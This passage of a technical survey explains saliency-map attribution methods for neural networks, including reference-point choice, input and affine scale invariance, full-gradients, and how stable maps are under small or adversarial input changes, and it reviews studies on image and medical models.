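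Their result is still a fair criticism of how people use these methods. Someone who leaves the reference point at zero may not know that the preprocessing has changed the comparison, and gradient times input and the basic rule of LRP have no setting for the reference point. Kindermans and colleagues write that integrated gradients can satisfy input invariance, depending on the reference point and the transformation. The disagreement is mostly about whether to blame the method or its default setting.

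### Carrying the reference point along

If the problem is that the comparison changes, the remedy is to apply the same shift to the reference point as to the data. Writing $\mathrm{IG}(x, x', f)$ for the scores at input $x$ with reference point $x'$, we then have

$$\mathrm{IG}(x + m,\; x' + m,\; f') = \mathrm{IG}(x, x', f)$$

for every $m$. The black reference point in the 2017 experiment satisfied this for the uniform shift but not for the checkerboard. A reference point that receives the checkerboard itself passes both tests.

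Shifting the reference point with the input also removes the forged map. In the two-pixel version of the cat experiment, the shift $(-1, 3)$ turned the image into $(0, 3)$ and made gradient times input return the desired map $(0, 3)$. If the reference point was $(0, 0)$ before the shift, it is now $(-1, 3)$. The image differs from it by $(1, 0)$, and multiplying this difference by the gradient $(2, 1)$ gives the original scores of $(2, 0)$. The same fix works for gradient times input if one multiplies the gradient by $x - x'$ instead of $x$. DeepLIFT is then input invariant too, because it compares each neuron's value at the input with its value at the reference point, and both values are the same in the two networks.

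One can store the reference point as an image file and preprocess it like every other image, so nobody needs to know the shift. This doesn't protect against someone who controls the preprocessing and treats the reference image differently. Someone who has only the shifted network and the shifted input values can't repair the saliency map, because they can't tell which value originally represented black.

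### Affine scale invariance

Sundararajan and Najmi state a more general version of this repair as a requirement, which they call affine scale invariance. Suppose someone replaces feature $i$ by $c\,x_i + d$, where $c$ is not zero, and changes the model to undo this:

$$f_2(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_n) = f_1\Big(x_1, \dots, \frac{x_i - d}{c}, \dots, x_n\Big).$$

The scores for $f_2$ must equal those for $f_1$ when both the input and the reference point have been converted. (The printed definition swaps the two functions. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) have them in the right order in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*.) So a feature's zero point and unit should not affect its score. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of temperature, which should get the same score whether the model uses Celsius or Fahrenheit.

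Integrated gradients satisfies the requirement, and the proof takes three steps. The conversion multiplies the distance between input and reference point by $c$, since $d$ cancels:

$$(c\,x_i + d) - (c\,x'_i + d) = c\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

The straight line between the old points becomes the straight line between the new ones, so each point on the new path corresponds to one on the old path. At corresponding points, the chain rule gives

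$$\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i}.$$

The product of the distance and the average gradient is therefore unchanged, and so are the gradients for the other features. Sun and Sundararajan prove this for a whole family of path methods, including the cost-sharing rule that integrated gradients is based on.

Suppose a model of illness adds 0.1 to a patient's risk score for every degree Celsius, the patient has a temperature of 39 °C, and the reference point is 37 °C. The temperature contributes $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. In Fahrenheit, the two temperatures are 102.2 and 98.6, the weight is $0.1/1.8$, and the contribution is again 0.2. If the reference point is the number 0 in each unit, the contribution is 3.9 in Celsius and about 5.7 in Fahrenheit. This is the same failure as in 2017. People would probably explain it by saying that 0 °F is a different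 temperature from 0 °C and that neither is a sensible comparison for a human body. Few would conclude that the method was wrong about the patient.

A constant shift is the special case with $c = 1$ and $d = m_i$, applied to each pixel in turn. Sundararajan and Najmi use such shifts in a proof that results from economics carry over to attribution. They move the reference point to zero and reverse the sign of every feature below it. Affine scale invariance guarantees that this doesn't affect the scores.

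### Changing the units

Affine scale invariance covers changes of unit as well as shifts. The gradient map changes with the unit, as the change from metres to centimetres showed. If we measure $x_1$ in units ten times smaller, the image $(1, 0)$ becomes $(10, 0)$ and the model becomes $0.2\,x_1 + x_2$.

The table shows the scores for this image under the uniform shift and the change of unit. The original reference point is $(0, 0)$, and the PatternAttribution scores are calculated, as before, for pixels that originally vary independently and equally.

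| Method | Original coding | Every pixel shifted by −1 | First pixel in units ten times finer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference point | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, reference point carried along | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| PatternAttribution | (1.6, 0.4) | (1.6, 0.4) | (1.6, 0.4) |

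The gradient map thus fails input invariance if the requirement covers changes of unit, but it would be odd to call the new gradient wrong, since an increase of 2 per old unit is the same as an increase of 0.2 per new unit. The ranking goes wrong because it compares a rate per new unit for one feature with a rate per old unit for the other. Sensitivities depend on the choice of unit, just as contributions depend on the choice of reference point.

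Multiplying each partial derivative by the typical spread of its feature in the training data removes this dependence. If both features originally have a standard deviation of 0.3, this gives $(0.6, 0.3)$ in either unit. For photographs, the problem is usually mild because all pixels share a unit. Dividing every pixel by 255 multiplies every partial derivative by 255 and leaves their ranking unchanged. The problem is more serious for a model whose inputs include age in years and income in euros, which have no natural common unit.

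The last two methods in the table pass both tests, but passing does not prove that a method's scores are right. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a method that always satisfies affine scale invariance and still gives credit to features the model ignores. It switches features on one at a time and, at each step, averages the model's output over the training examples that match the input on the features switched on so far. Each feature's score is the average change in this value when the feature is switched on, taken over all possible orders.

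In their example, the output is the square of the second feature, and the first feature has no effect. In nearly all the data, the first feature is 1 and the second is 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. The input being explained is a very rare example in which both features are 5, so the output is 25. Learning either feature is enough to identify this example, so whichever is learned first gets credit for the full increase of 22.5. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 11.25. Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same problem in a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes from ten features. The method gave nonzero scores to seven features that had no effect on the prediction.

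### Credit in the bias term

The shift moves credit from the pixels to the bias term. In the original two-pixel network, the output of 2 consists of 2 from the first pixel, 0 from the second and 0 from the bias. In the shifted network, it consists of 0, −1 and 3. The bias has gained the 2 lost by the first pixel and the 1 lost by the second. The value 3 is also the output for an input of $(0, 0)$, which is now a white image, so the shifted network starts from its output for white and subtracts 1 because the second pixel is black. The three terms still sum to 2, but gradient times input shows only the two pixel terms.

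Srinivas and Fleuret turn this observation into an exact formula for ReLU networks. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $k$ multiplies the output by $k$ too, so $f(kx) = k f(x)$. Differentiating with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ shows that the gradient times the input, summed over the features, equals the output. A network with biases reduces to this case if one treats each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. This gives

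$$f(x) = \sum_{i} x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{k} b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k},$$

where the second sum covers every bias in the network. Srinivas and Fleuret call the input gradients $\partial f / \partial x_i$ together with the bias parts $b_k\,\partial f / \partial b_k$ the full-gradients of the network. The input gradients measure sensitivity, and together with the input and the bias parts they recover the whole output.

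The bias parts can be large. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored average from the values in each layer and rescales them. These stored averages act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that they are often much larger than the ordinary biases in practical networks. A map that covers only the pixels may therefore leave out much of the calculation.

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, adds all the bias parts into a single number for each class. This number equals the part of the output that LRP leaves undistributed when its denominators include the biases. The two equivalent networks $f$ and $g$ that Sundararajan and colleagues used against DeepLIFT illustrate this. At the input $(3, 1)$, LRP gives 3 and −1, which add up to 2, although the output is 1. The missing −1 is the bias, which belongs to a neuron in the last layer of $f$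 and to one in the first layer of $g$. A list of separate bias parts would therefore differ between the two networks, whereas the total depends only on the function that the network computes near the input, except at points where a neuron is about to switch on or off.

### Why one score per input is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a saliency map cannot, in general, satisfy both the loose form of completeness and a property they call *weak dependence*. Weak dependence means that within each region where the network computes one linear function $w \cdot x + b$, the map depends only on $w$ and $b$.

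Suppose a map has both properties. Because it has only $d$ scores for the $d + 1$ numbers in $w$ and $b$, two different linear functions must share a map. By completeness, the map and the input determine the output, so the two functions have equal outputs at every point in the region. But linear functions that agree throughout a region are identical, which is a contradiction.

For example, the two networks in the shift experiment, $2x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1 + x_2 + 3$, both have the gradient map $(2, 1)$, so the map and the input $(1, 0)$ don't determine whether the output is 2 or 5. The gradient map ignores the bias, so it passes the shift test but can't be complete.

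The proof implicitly assumes that small changes to the weights cause only small changes to the map. Without this assumption, one could encode $d + 1$ numbers in $d$ by interleaving their digits. Nobody could read such a map, so this exception has no practical importance.

The exceptions that Srinivas and Fleuret list are more relevant. They also consider a version of completeness in which one has to recover only the difference $f(x) - f(x')$. If the input and the reference point lie in the same region, the bias cancels:

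$$f(x) - f(x') = w \cdot (x - x').$$

The gradient is then enough to recover the difference. The same is true for networks without biases if the map at the reference point is also available. The conflict therefore arises only when the network has biases and the path from the reference point to the input crosses into another region.

This also explains their example against integrated gradients, whose function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ up to the point $(1, 1)$ and $3x_1 + x_2$ beyond it. For an input $(t, t)$ with $t$ above 1 and a reference point of $(0, 0)$, the path spends one unit in the first region and $t - 1$ units in the second. The scores are

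$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1 + 3(t - 1) = 3t - 2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3 + (t - 1) = t + 2.$$

The second feature gets more attribution at $(1.5, 1.5)$, both features get 4 at $(2, 2)$, and the first gets more at $(4, 4)$, although the gradient is $(3, 1)$ at all three points.

If the reference point is $(1, 1)$ instead, the path stays in the second region and the scores are $(1.5, 0.5)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(9, 3)$. The first feature's score is always three times the second's. The ranking that Srinivas and Fleuret find counter-intuitive comes from a reference point in a region where the second feature matters more. If the user wants a comparison with that point, the ranking is right. The scores still grow with $t$ when the reference point is $(1, 1)$, so integrated gradients still violates weak dependence.

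### Full-gradients under a shift

Full-gradients include the bias, but a constant shift still changes them. In the two-pixel network, the input gradients are $(2, 1)$ before and after the shift, but the bias part changes from 0 to 3. In a deep network, the shift changes the bias parts of the first layer and leaves those of later layers unchanged. Full-gradients therefore fail input invariance if it requires the whole explanation to stay the same.

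FullGrad, the heatmap that Srinivas and Fleuret build from them, is also affected. It takes the absolute values of gradient times input, rescales them, and adds a similar map for each set of biases in the convolutional layers. The first part changes for the same reason as ordinary gradient times input, and the bias maps of the first layer change too. There is no general reason for these changes to cancel, especially after taking absolute values.

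The change from 0 to 3 is nevertheless correct as a description of the network in its new coding. It records exactly what the developer did to the bias. To make the decomposition independent of the coding, one can again use a reference point and split the output into

$$f(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) + r,$$

where $r$ is whatever remains. With a black reference point carried along, the two-pixel network gives the scores $(2, 0)$ and a remainder of 0 in both codings. A complete account of the output thus still needs a reference point if it is to survive the shift.

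Srinivas and Fleuret read input invariance differently from the 2017 paper, as a stronger form of weak dependence. This would mean that every method that satisfies input invariance also satisfies weak dependence. But integrated gradients returns the same map after every constant shift if the reference point is shifted with the input, and its scores still vary within a region, so it violates weak dependence. Weak dependence does not imply input invariance either. A map that adds $b$ to each weight satisfies weak dependence because it uses only $w$ and $b$, but the shift changes that map from $(2, 1)$ to $(5, 4)$.

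Weak dependence compares two inputs to one network, while the 2017 test compares two networks that receive the same picture. The two requirements can conflict. When the input in the last example moves from $(1.5, 1.5)$ to $(4, 4)$, the output rises from 6 to 16. A map that reflects the output's sensitivity should arguably change too, but weak dependence requires it to stay the same.

Srinivas and Fleuret also suggest that the failures reported in 2017 may be unavoidable, because Kindermans and colleagues judged contribution methods by a standard suited to sensitivities. They are partly right, since the gradient map passed easily because it doesn't measure contributions. But the impossibility result doesn't make the shift failures unavoidable, because shifting the reference point with the input removes them while preserving completeness.

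### How much the choice of reference point matters

Moving the reference point with the data keeps the maps consistent, but someone still has to choose the original reference point. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines this choice for integrated gradients with Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black reference point, the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. The paper also lets readers choose other colours and see the scores disappear from the parts of the object that have that colour. The problem in the black ball example therefore occurs with any reference colour.

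This is partly intentional, because the reference value is supposed to represent an absent feature. But the network may have learned to use that value as information. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a reference point of zero, a blood sugar level of zero would get a score of zero, even though it would be fatal.

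They discuss several alternatives, each with a drawback. One gives every pixel the allowed value farthest from its actual value, so no pixel matches its reference. But the resulting image contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents absence. Another is a blurred copy of the image, which favours fine detail because blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. A third is random noise, in which some pixels match the original by chance. Averaging the maps over many noisy reference points reduces this problem.

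Another method, expected gradients, averages over images from the training set, so each score measures a pixel's contribution relative to a range of real images. This avoids blindness to a single colour, but it takes more computation before the scores settle.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared these options but did not find a best reference point. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and measured how quickly the output fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other reference points. The blurred reference point did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them. This hints that the test is circular, since removing a pixel means replacing it with something, and the replacement is itself a kind of reference value. In another test, they removed a box around the centre of each map's scores. All the reference points did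 about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

Later papers haven't settled how to choose a reference point. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients helps with the choice but often gives too much weight to irrelevant background, probably because a photograph's background usually differs from those in the training images, so its pixels are far from their reference values. *GANMEX*, a paper on using a generative network to construct reference points, says that researchers typically treat the choice as an afterthought and use an image of one uniform value by default.

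The shift test helps narrow the options by showing which reference points move with the data. The table is for the case where the user recomputes the reference point from the shifted data and every pixel has the same range of allowed values.

| Reference point | Moves with a uniform shift? | Moves with a checkerboard shift? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number zero | No | No | Its meaning depends on the coding |
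| Darkest value in the dataset | Yes | No | Black pixels score zero |
| Farthest allowed value | Yes | No | It contains information about the image |
| Blurred copy of the image | Yes | No | It favours fine detail |
| Uniform noise | Yes | No | It requires averaging over many samples |
| Images from the training set | Yes | Yes | It can overrate the background |

The blurred copy fails the checkerboard test because blurring turns the checkerboard into an almost even grey. The pattern therefore remains in the difference between the image and this reference point, and so appears in the map. Training images pass because each receives the same checkerboard as the image under study.

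A principled reference point should move with the data and also represent a comparison that the user can describe without mentioning pixel codes, such as a healthy retina or a typical approved applicant. The network's output at the reference point matters too, because the scores explain only the difference from that output. In the shifted two-pixel network, the output is 3 for a white reference point and 2 for the image, so the scores explain why the image's output is 1 lower. Explaining why the output is as high as 2 would require a reference point with a lower output.

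The path between the reference point and the input also matters, because a realistic reference point does not guarantee realistic images along the path. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim version of the photograph, which a network may handle sensibly. Expected gradients uses many mixtures of unrelated photographs, and the midpoint between two of these is a double exposure unlike anything in the training data.

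These requirements can leave several candidates, and Sundararajan and Najmi accept that in some situations no single reference point is compelling. They suggest averaging over several in such cases, but the average may hide a disagreement. In the example of $x_1 x_2$, averaging the maps for the reference points $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ gives $(0.25, 0.75)$, which matches neither map. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report the assumptions behind an attribution, including its reference point, together with the map. Where two sensible reference points lead to different rankings, showing both maps would be more informative than showing their average.

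## Stability under small changes to the input

One can also keep the network fixed and change the picture slightly, rather than shifting the coding and correcting the biases. Suppose a hospital scans a patient twice, the scans look identical, and the network makes the same diagnosis with the same confidence. A doctor would expect the two saliency maps to look alike too. A method is locally stable if it gives similar explanations for nearby inputs with nearly the same output.

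A method can have local stability without input invariance, or the reverse. In the linear network $2x_1 + x_2$, gradient times input gives the scores $(2x_1, x_2)$. These change only slightly when the image changes slightly, although a constant shift can overturn them. The gradient map passes the constant-shift test for every network, but its scores can jump between two similar images. A network that returns the brighter of two pixels is enough to show this:

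$$f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

At the image $(0.51, 0.50)$, the output is 0.51 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. Changing each pixel by 0.01 to get $(0.50, 0.51)$ leaves the output at 0.51 but changes the gradient to $(0, 1)$, which moves all of the importance from one pixel to the other. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black reference point both jump in the same way, from $(0.51, 0)$ to $(0, 0.51)$. The scores add up to the output in both cases, so completeness doesn't rule out such jumps.

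### How far a map can move

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, asked how far a map can move in the worst case. Let $E(x)$ be the map for the image $x$, $\delta$ a change to the image, and $D$ a measure of how much two maps differ. The problem is to find

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(E(x),\, E(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon, \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) = \text{label}(x).$$

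The bound $\varepsilon$ keeps every pixel so close to its original value that a person can't see the difference, and the condition on the label keeps the predicted class the same. Ghorbani and colleagues divided each map by its total, so that only the pixels' relative importance counts. They compared maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order, and by how many of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels the maps share.

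They tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using a small classifier called SqueezeNet. When they randomly moved each pixel up or down by 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, fewer than 30 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average with each of the three methods. Changes designed to disturb the map lowered both measures much further without changing any label. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb. The maps were more stable for the much smaller photographs in another collection, CIFAR-10, which fits their explanation that many tiny changes can add up to a large effect when an image has many pixels.

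An overlap of 30 per cent is still well above chance. In an image of 50,000 pixels, two unrelated selections of 1,000 would share only about 20, or 2 per cent. The measure also overstates the change, because it counts a pixel as lost even if its score has only moved to the next pixel. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, and that the movement of a map's centre best matched the changes people notice. Random noise thus mostly reorders individual pixels, whereas a designed change can move the whole map. In one example, the network correctly recognises a truck, but after the change all three methods highlight a cloud above it.

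They found similar instability in influence functions, which explain a prediction by scoring the training examples instead of the pixels. An example scores highly if giving it more weight in training would strongly affect the network's error on the image being explained. The network in this test distinguished roses from sunflowers. After a designed change of size 8, on average only 2 of the 5 most influential training images remained in the top 5, and the scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. After random noise of a similar size, the rank correlation was still about 0.8. In one case, the most influential images for a sunflower changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses, although the network had become more confident that the image showed a sunflower.

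Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a harder goal. They chose a target map in advance and looked for an altered image that satisfies three conditions:

1. The network's output stays approximately the same.
2. The map for the altered image is close to the target.
3. A person can hardly see the change.

They ran the test on 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six methods, with VGG-16 as the classifier and the map of another photograph as the target. In their illustration, a picture of a dog receives the map of a cat under all six methods. The network classified every altered image as before, and the median change in its class probabilities was about 0.001. They got comparable results for gradient maps on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and the manipulation also worked for LRP on CIFAR-10.

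Kindermans and colleagues had also manipulated a saliency map to show a cat, but they had to control the preprocessing and the network's biases, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues only had to alter the image. The gradient map, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution all passed the constant-shift tests, yet Dombrowski and colleagues could manipulate all three. PatternAttribution is independent of the pixel values only as long as the same neurons are active, and changing the image can change which neurons are active.

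### A stability score for one input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a number for how unstable a method is near one input:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|E(x) - E(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

This is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the input. For the two images in the example above, the gradient maps are $\sqrt{2}$ apart and the images are $0.01\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the ratio is 100. For integrated gradients it is 51.

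This quantity depends on the units of the scores and the inputs, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it unitless and use it to compare methods. Converting pixels from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0 to 255 makes gradients 255 times smaller and distances between images 255 times larger. The ratio therefore falls by a factor of 65,025 for the gradient map, but by only 255 for gradient times input. A fair comparison needs maps on a common scale, for example by dividing each map by its total, as Ghorbani and colleagues did. The formula also doesn't require the model's output to stay the same, so a high value may partly reflect a real change in the prediction.

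A second version of the score compares $x$ only with other examples from the test set. This suits categorical data, where adding a tiny amount to an input makes no sense, and it ensures that every input in the comparison is real. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, with about 600 test examples.

In their most striking example, a ResNet classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and an altered version 0.7307, but the gradient maps look very different. This search takes so much computation that they could run it on only a few photographs. On smaller problems, LIME and SHAP were less stable than the gradient-based methods. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of an input. SHAP approximates the method from economics that switches the features on one at a time. Both usually draw their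 altered copies at random, so some of this instability may be sampling noise.

### Tests on newer networks

The networks in these studies are now old, and both Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues needed access to the network's gradients to design their changes. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) tested whether someone who sees only predictions and explanations can disturb a map in a single step. They took a photograph from the class that the network ranked second and blended a faint trace of it into the image. They compared the effect with that of plain noise on ResNet-18 and on ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which is a newer type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches. One of the methods they tested, DeepLIFT SHAP, averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference points.

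The table gives their results for the weakest blend, applied to a fifth of the available features. The change in a map is the sum of the absolute differences between its old and new scores, divided by the sum of the old scores. It can exceed 100 per cent, since two maps with equal totals and no pixels in common differ by 200 per cent.

| Network | Method | Change in map, blend | Change in map, noise | Change in confidence, blend | Change in confidence, noise |
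|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Gradient map | 56.4% | 45.7% | 1.47 points | 0.62 points |
| ResNet-18 | Integrated gradients | 52.1% | 45.6% | 1.41 points | 0.62 points |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 49.0% | 41.9% | 1.45 points | 0.62 points |
| ViT-B16 | Gradient map | 57.7% | 30.3% | 0.93 points | 0.29 points |
| ViT-B16 | Integrated gradients | 49.1% | 17.8% | 1.50 points | 0.29 points |
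| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 88.6% | 41.1% | 1.44 points | 0.29 points |

On ResNet-18, the blend does only slightly better than noise. With just 1 per cent of the features covered, noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP maps by 15.1 per cent and the blend changed them by 11.5 per cent. The blend has a clearer advantage on ViT-B16, but it also changes the confidence more. Stronger noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP maps of ViT-B16 by 92.7 per cent and the confidence by 1.22 points, so the blend doesn't keep the prediction more stable than noise does. At the strongest settings, the blend changed the confidence by more than 10 points, so Pesce and colleagues' claim that the maps can change dramatically "without changing the predictive probabilities" is too strong. Their results do show that a map can be disturbed without special access or a long search.

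In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with texts. Its heatmaps show how similar each patch of an image is to a given text, such as "bench". In one example, the altered photograph still matches "bench", but the heatmap highlights the wall instead of the bench. They measured the overlap between the top patches before and after the change as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either set. Across three versions of CLIP, the overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, and 0.56 to 0.61 and 0.73 to 0.87 on the photograph collections MS-COCO and Flickr30k, respectively. No class probability changed by more than 0.004.

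An overlap of 0.45 means about 62 per cent of the top patches stayed in place, and one of 0.87 means about 93 per cent did. The maps moved, but this is far from the arbitrary manipulation that Babadi and Karimipour describe in their conclusion. It is also unclear how much of the movement came from targeting the map. They ran a version of the search that aimed only to keep the prediction and separate the patches' matches, without the main term for moving the map. They write that this version barely affected the map, but its overlap was 0.72, lower than the full version's 0.79.

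### Medical images

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in medical imaging in *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps*. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) followed with a larger study, *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, which used 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain scans. They scored seven methods on robustness and sensitivity, using a correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the map. A robust map stays the same when the prediction does, and a sensitive map changes when the prediction does. On the chest X-rays, the best robustness score was 0.12 (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.25), and the best sensitivity score was 0.25.

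Two radiologists also looked at 270 pairs of X-rays and correctly identified the altered images in less than 44.8 per cent of cases. If they had to choose one image from each pair, guessing would have given 50 per cent. Expert readers therefore can't be expected to notice such changes.

The low sensitivity scores matter as much as the low robustness scores. In a commercial prototype, Zhang and colleagues found changes that reduced the accuracy measure by 8.6 per cent but left the saliency map unaffected. A map that never changes is perfectly stable but gives no information about the network, so a test of local stability needs to be paired with a test using changes that affect the prediction.

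The deliberate tampering described so far may be rare in a hospital, but ordinary noise is common. *CAMEO* (2026) reports a test of Grad-CAM on 3,000 images of skin conditions with very slight random noise. The similarity between the maps before and after the noise was added averaged 0.758, where 1 means identical. For 24.8 per cent of the images it fell below 0.7, the threshold for flagging a map as unstable. The choice of threshold is a matter of judgement, but because Grad-CAM maps are coarse, these differences are less likely to be a mere reshuffling of neighbouring pixels than those in the gradient maps on SqueezeNet.

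### Same label and same output

An unstable map is more surprising when more of the prediction stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues require only that the label, the class with the highest score, stay the same, so a network's confidence could fall from 95 to 40 per cent. They report that confidence did not change significantly in their experiments, but their formal problem allows it to. Dombrowski and colleagues set a stricter condition by trying to preserve the probabilities of all classes. If the whole list of probabilities changes by 0.001, no single probability has moved by more than 0.001.

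A network's class scores can still change when its probabilities barely do. A final step called softmax converts the scores into probabilities and compresses large differences between them. With two classes, a lead of 10 in the score gives a probability of 0.99995, and a lead of 15 gives 0.9999997. Saliency methods often explain the score before softmax, so a fair test should hold that score constant too. Dombrowski and colleagues did this in their experiments with other networks.

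With CLIP, a small change in probability is weak evidence that the prediction stayed the same. Babadi and Karimipour compared their method with standard attacks that try to change the label, and some of these attacks succeeded even though no probability changed by more than 0.0016. This suggests that the model spread its probability thinly over many texts. If it were spread evenly over 1,000 texts, each would have a probability of 0.001, and a change of 0.004 would be large. However, they report that their own method left the label unchanged in both examples in this comparison.

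Altering the input also changed the model's internal summary of the image. On ImageNet, the summaries before and after had a cosine similarity of about 0.81 for the two smaller versions of CLIP, whose heatmaps also changed the most. Some of the change in the heatmaps may therefore reflect a real change in how the model represented the image.

Two images can have entirely different gradients even when their outputs are identical. The two-pixel network returns exactly 0.51 for both images, but a different pixel determines the output each time.

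### Whether the network or the method is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues raise the main objection to their own result. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one input, so if a small change to the input really changes the sensitivity, the map should change too. On this view, the network is fragile and the method works as intended. The two-pixel network supports this objection. At $(0.51, 0.50)$, brightening the second pixel by less than 0.01 has no effect, so its score of zero is correct. At $(0.50, 0.51)$, the same is true of the first pixel. A map that gave both pixels equal scores would misrepresent the sensitivity at both images.

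If this is correct, changing the network should change how stable the maps are, even if the method stays the same. Several medical studies suggest that it does. In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, the network whose predictions best withstood small changes to X-rays, skin images and eye scans also had maps that changed little. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) compares the gradient maps of two networks for medical scans, one that resists deliberate changes to the image and one that doesn't. The less resistant network's map looks less anatomically meaningful. That network relies on patterns that help with classification, but a tiny change can turn them into evidence for another class. If it uses such patterns, a correct map has to show them.

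Training on deliberately altered images can make a network more resistant to small changes in its input. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, six radiologists rated how well saliency maps pointed to the disease, and networks with one form of this training scored significantly better than an ordinary network. The ratings show that the maps became more useful to radiologists, but the ordinary network's maps may still have been correct, because that network may have relied on the wrong parts of the image.

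The objection is strongest for gradient maps, because the gradient is a well-defined property of the network at each input. It is weaker for guided backpropagation. That method's map is not the derivative of the network's output, so a change in the derivative does not justify a jump in the map.

For methods that measure contributions, instability also depends on the choice of method. We can score the pixels in the earlier two-pixel network by switching them on one at a time from a black image and averaging what each adds over both orders. At $(0.51, 0.50)$, the first pixel adds 0.51 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, which averages to 0.26. The second pixel adds 0.50 or nothing, which averages to 0.25. At $(0.50, 0.51)$, the scores are 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated gradients moved the whole output from one pixel to the other, while this method moves only 0.01. Both methods satisfy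 completeness and use the same network, reference point and images, so the network alone can't be the cause of the jump.

The more stable scores aren't necessarily better, because they show that either pixel alone would have produced nearly the same output, but not that only the brighter one affects it at the current input. Stability in this small example also doesn't guarantee stability in practice, as the tests of SHAP showed. ViT-B16 further complicates the view that fragile networks explain fragile maps. Noise affected its predictions less than ResNet-18's, but the blended images changed its DeepLIFT SHAP maps far more.

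Whether the objection is a sufficient answer depends on what the reader wants to know. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola distinguish between tracing an output back to the input exactly, as in debugging, and understanding the phenomenon the network models. A developer debugging a network wants to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise. An unstable map is useful here because it may show that the network relies on fragile patterns. The developer can also compute maps for many similar images, and test a gradient map by changing a pixel slightly and running the network again.

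A doctor usually sees one scan and one saliency map. If the map highlights a spot in the lung, the doctor is likely to conclude that the network diagnosed pneumonia because of that spot, and may examine it more closely or, in an example from Ghorbani and colleagues, biopsy it. That conclusion is about the patient, so it should also hold for a second scan that looks the same. A gradient map only describes how the output would respond to tiny changes in this particular scan, so it can be entirely correct without supporting the doctor's conclusion. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore argue that an explanation meant for understanding may have to be more stable than the network itself.

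The doctor also can't tell from the map whether it is stable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, found that none of the explanation methods it tested remained robust when the images were heavily corrupted, even though accuracy could remain high. These changes were larger than the ones discussed so far, but the doctor was still left with a confident, correct prediction and a plausible but unreliable map. The study recommends human review when confidence is low or the image is badly corrupted, and advises against using the map as a second check in those cases. Software could compute the map for several slightly altered copies of a scan and warn the doctor if the maps differ. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers maps with a guarantee against input changes below a certain size. How much a map can vary between neighbouring images depends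 on how sharply the network's gradient changes direction between them.

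## Curvature, smoothing and more stable maps

A saliency map can change while the output stays the same because the two depend on different derivatives. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of all partial derivatives, which is the gradient map before one drops the signs. It determines how the output responds to a small change $\delta$ in the image. The gradient's own response depends on the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives:

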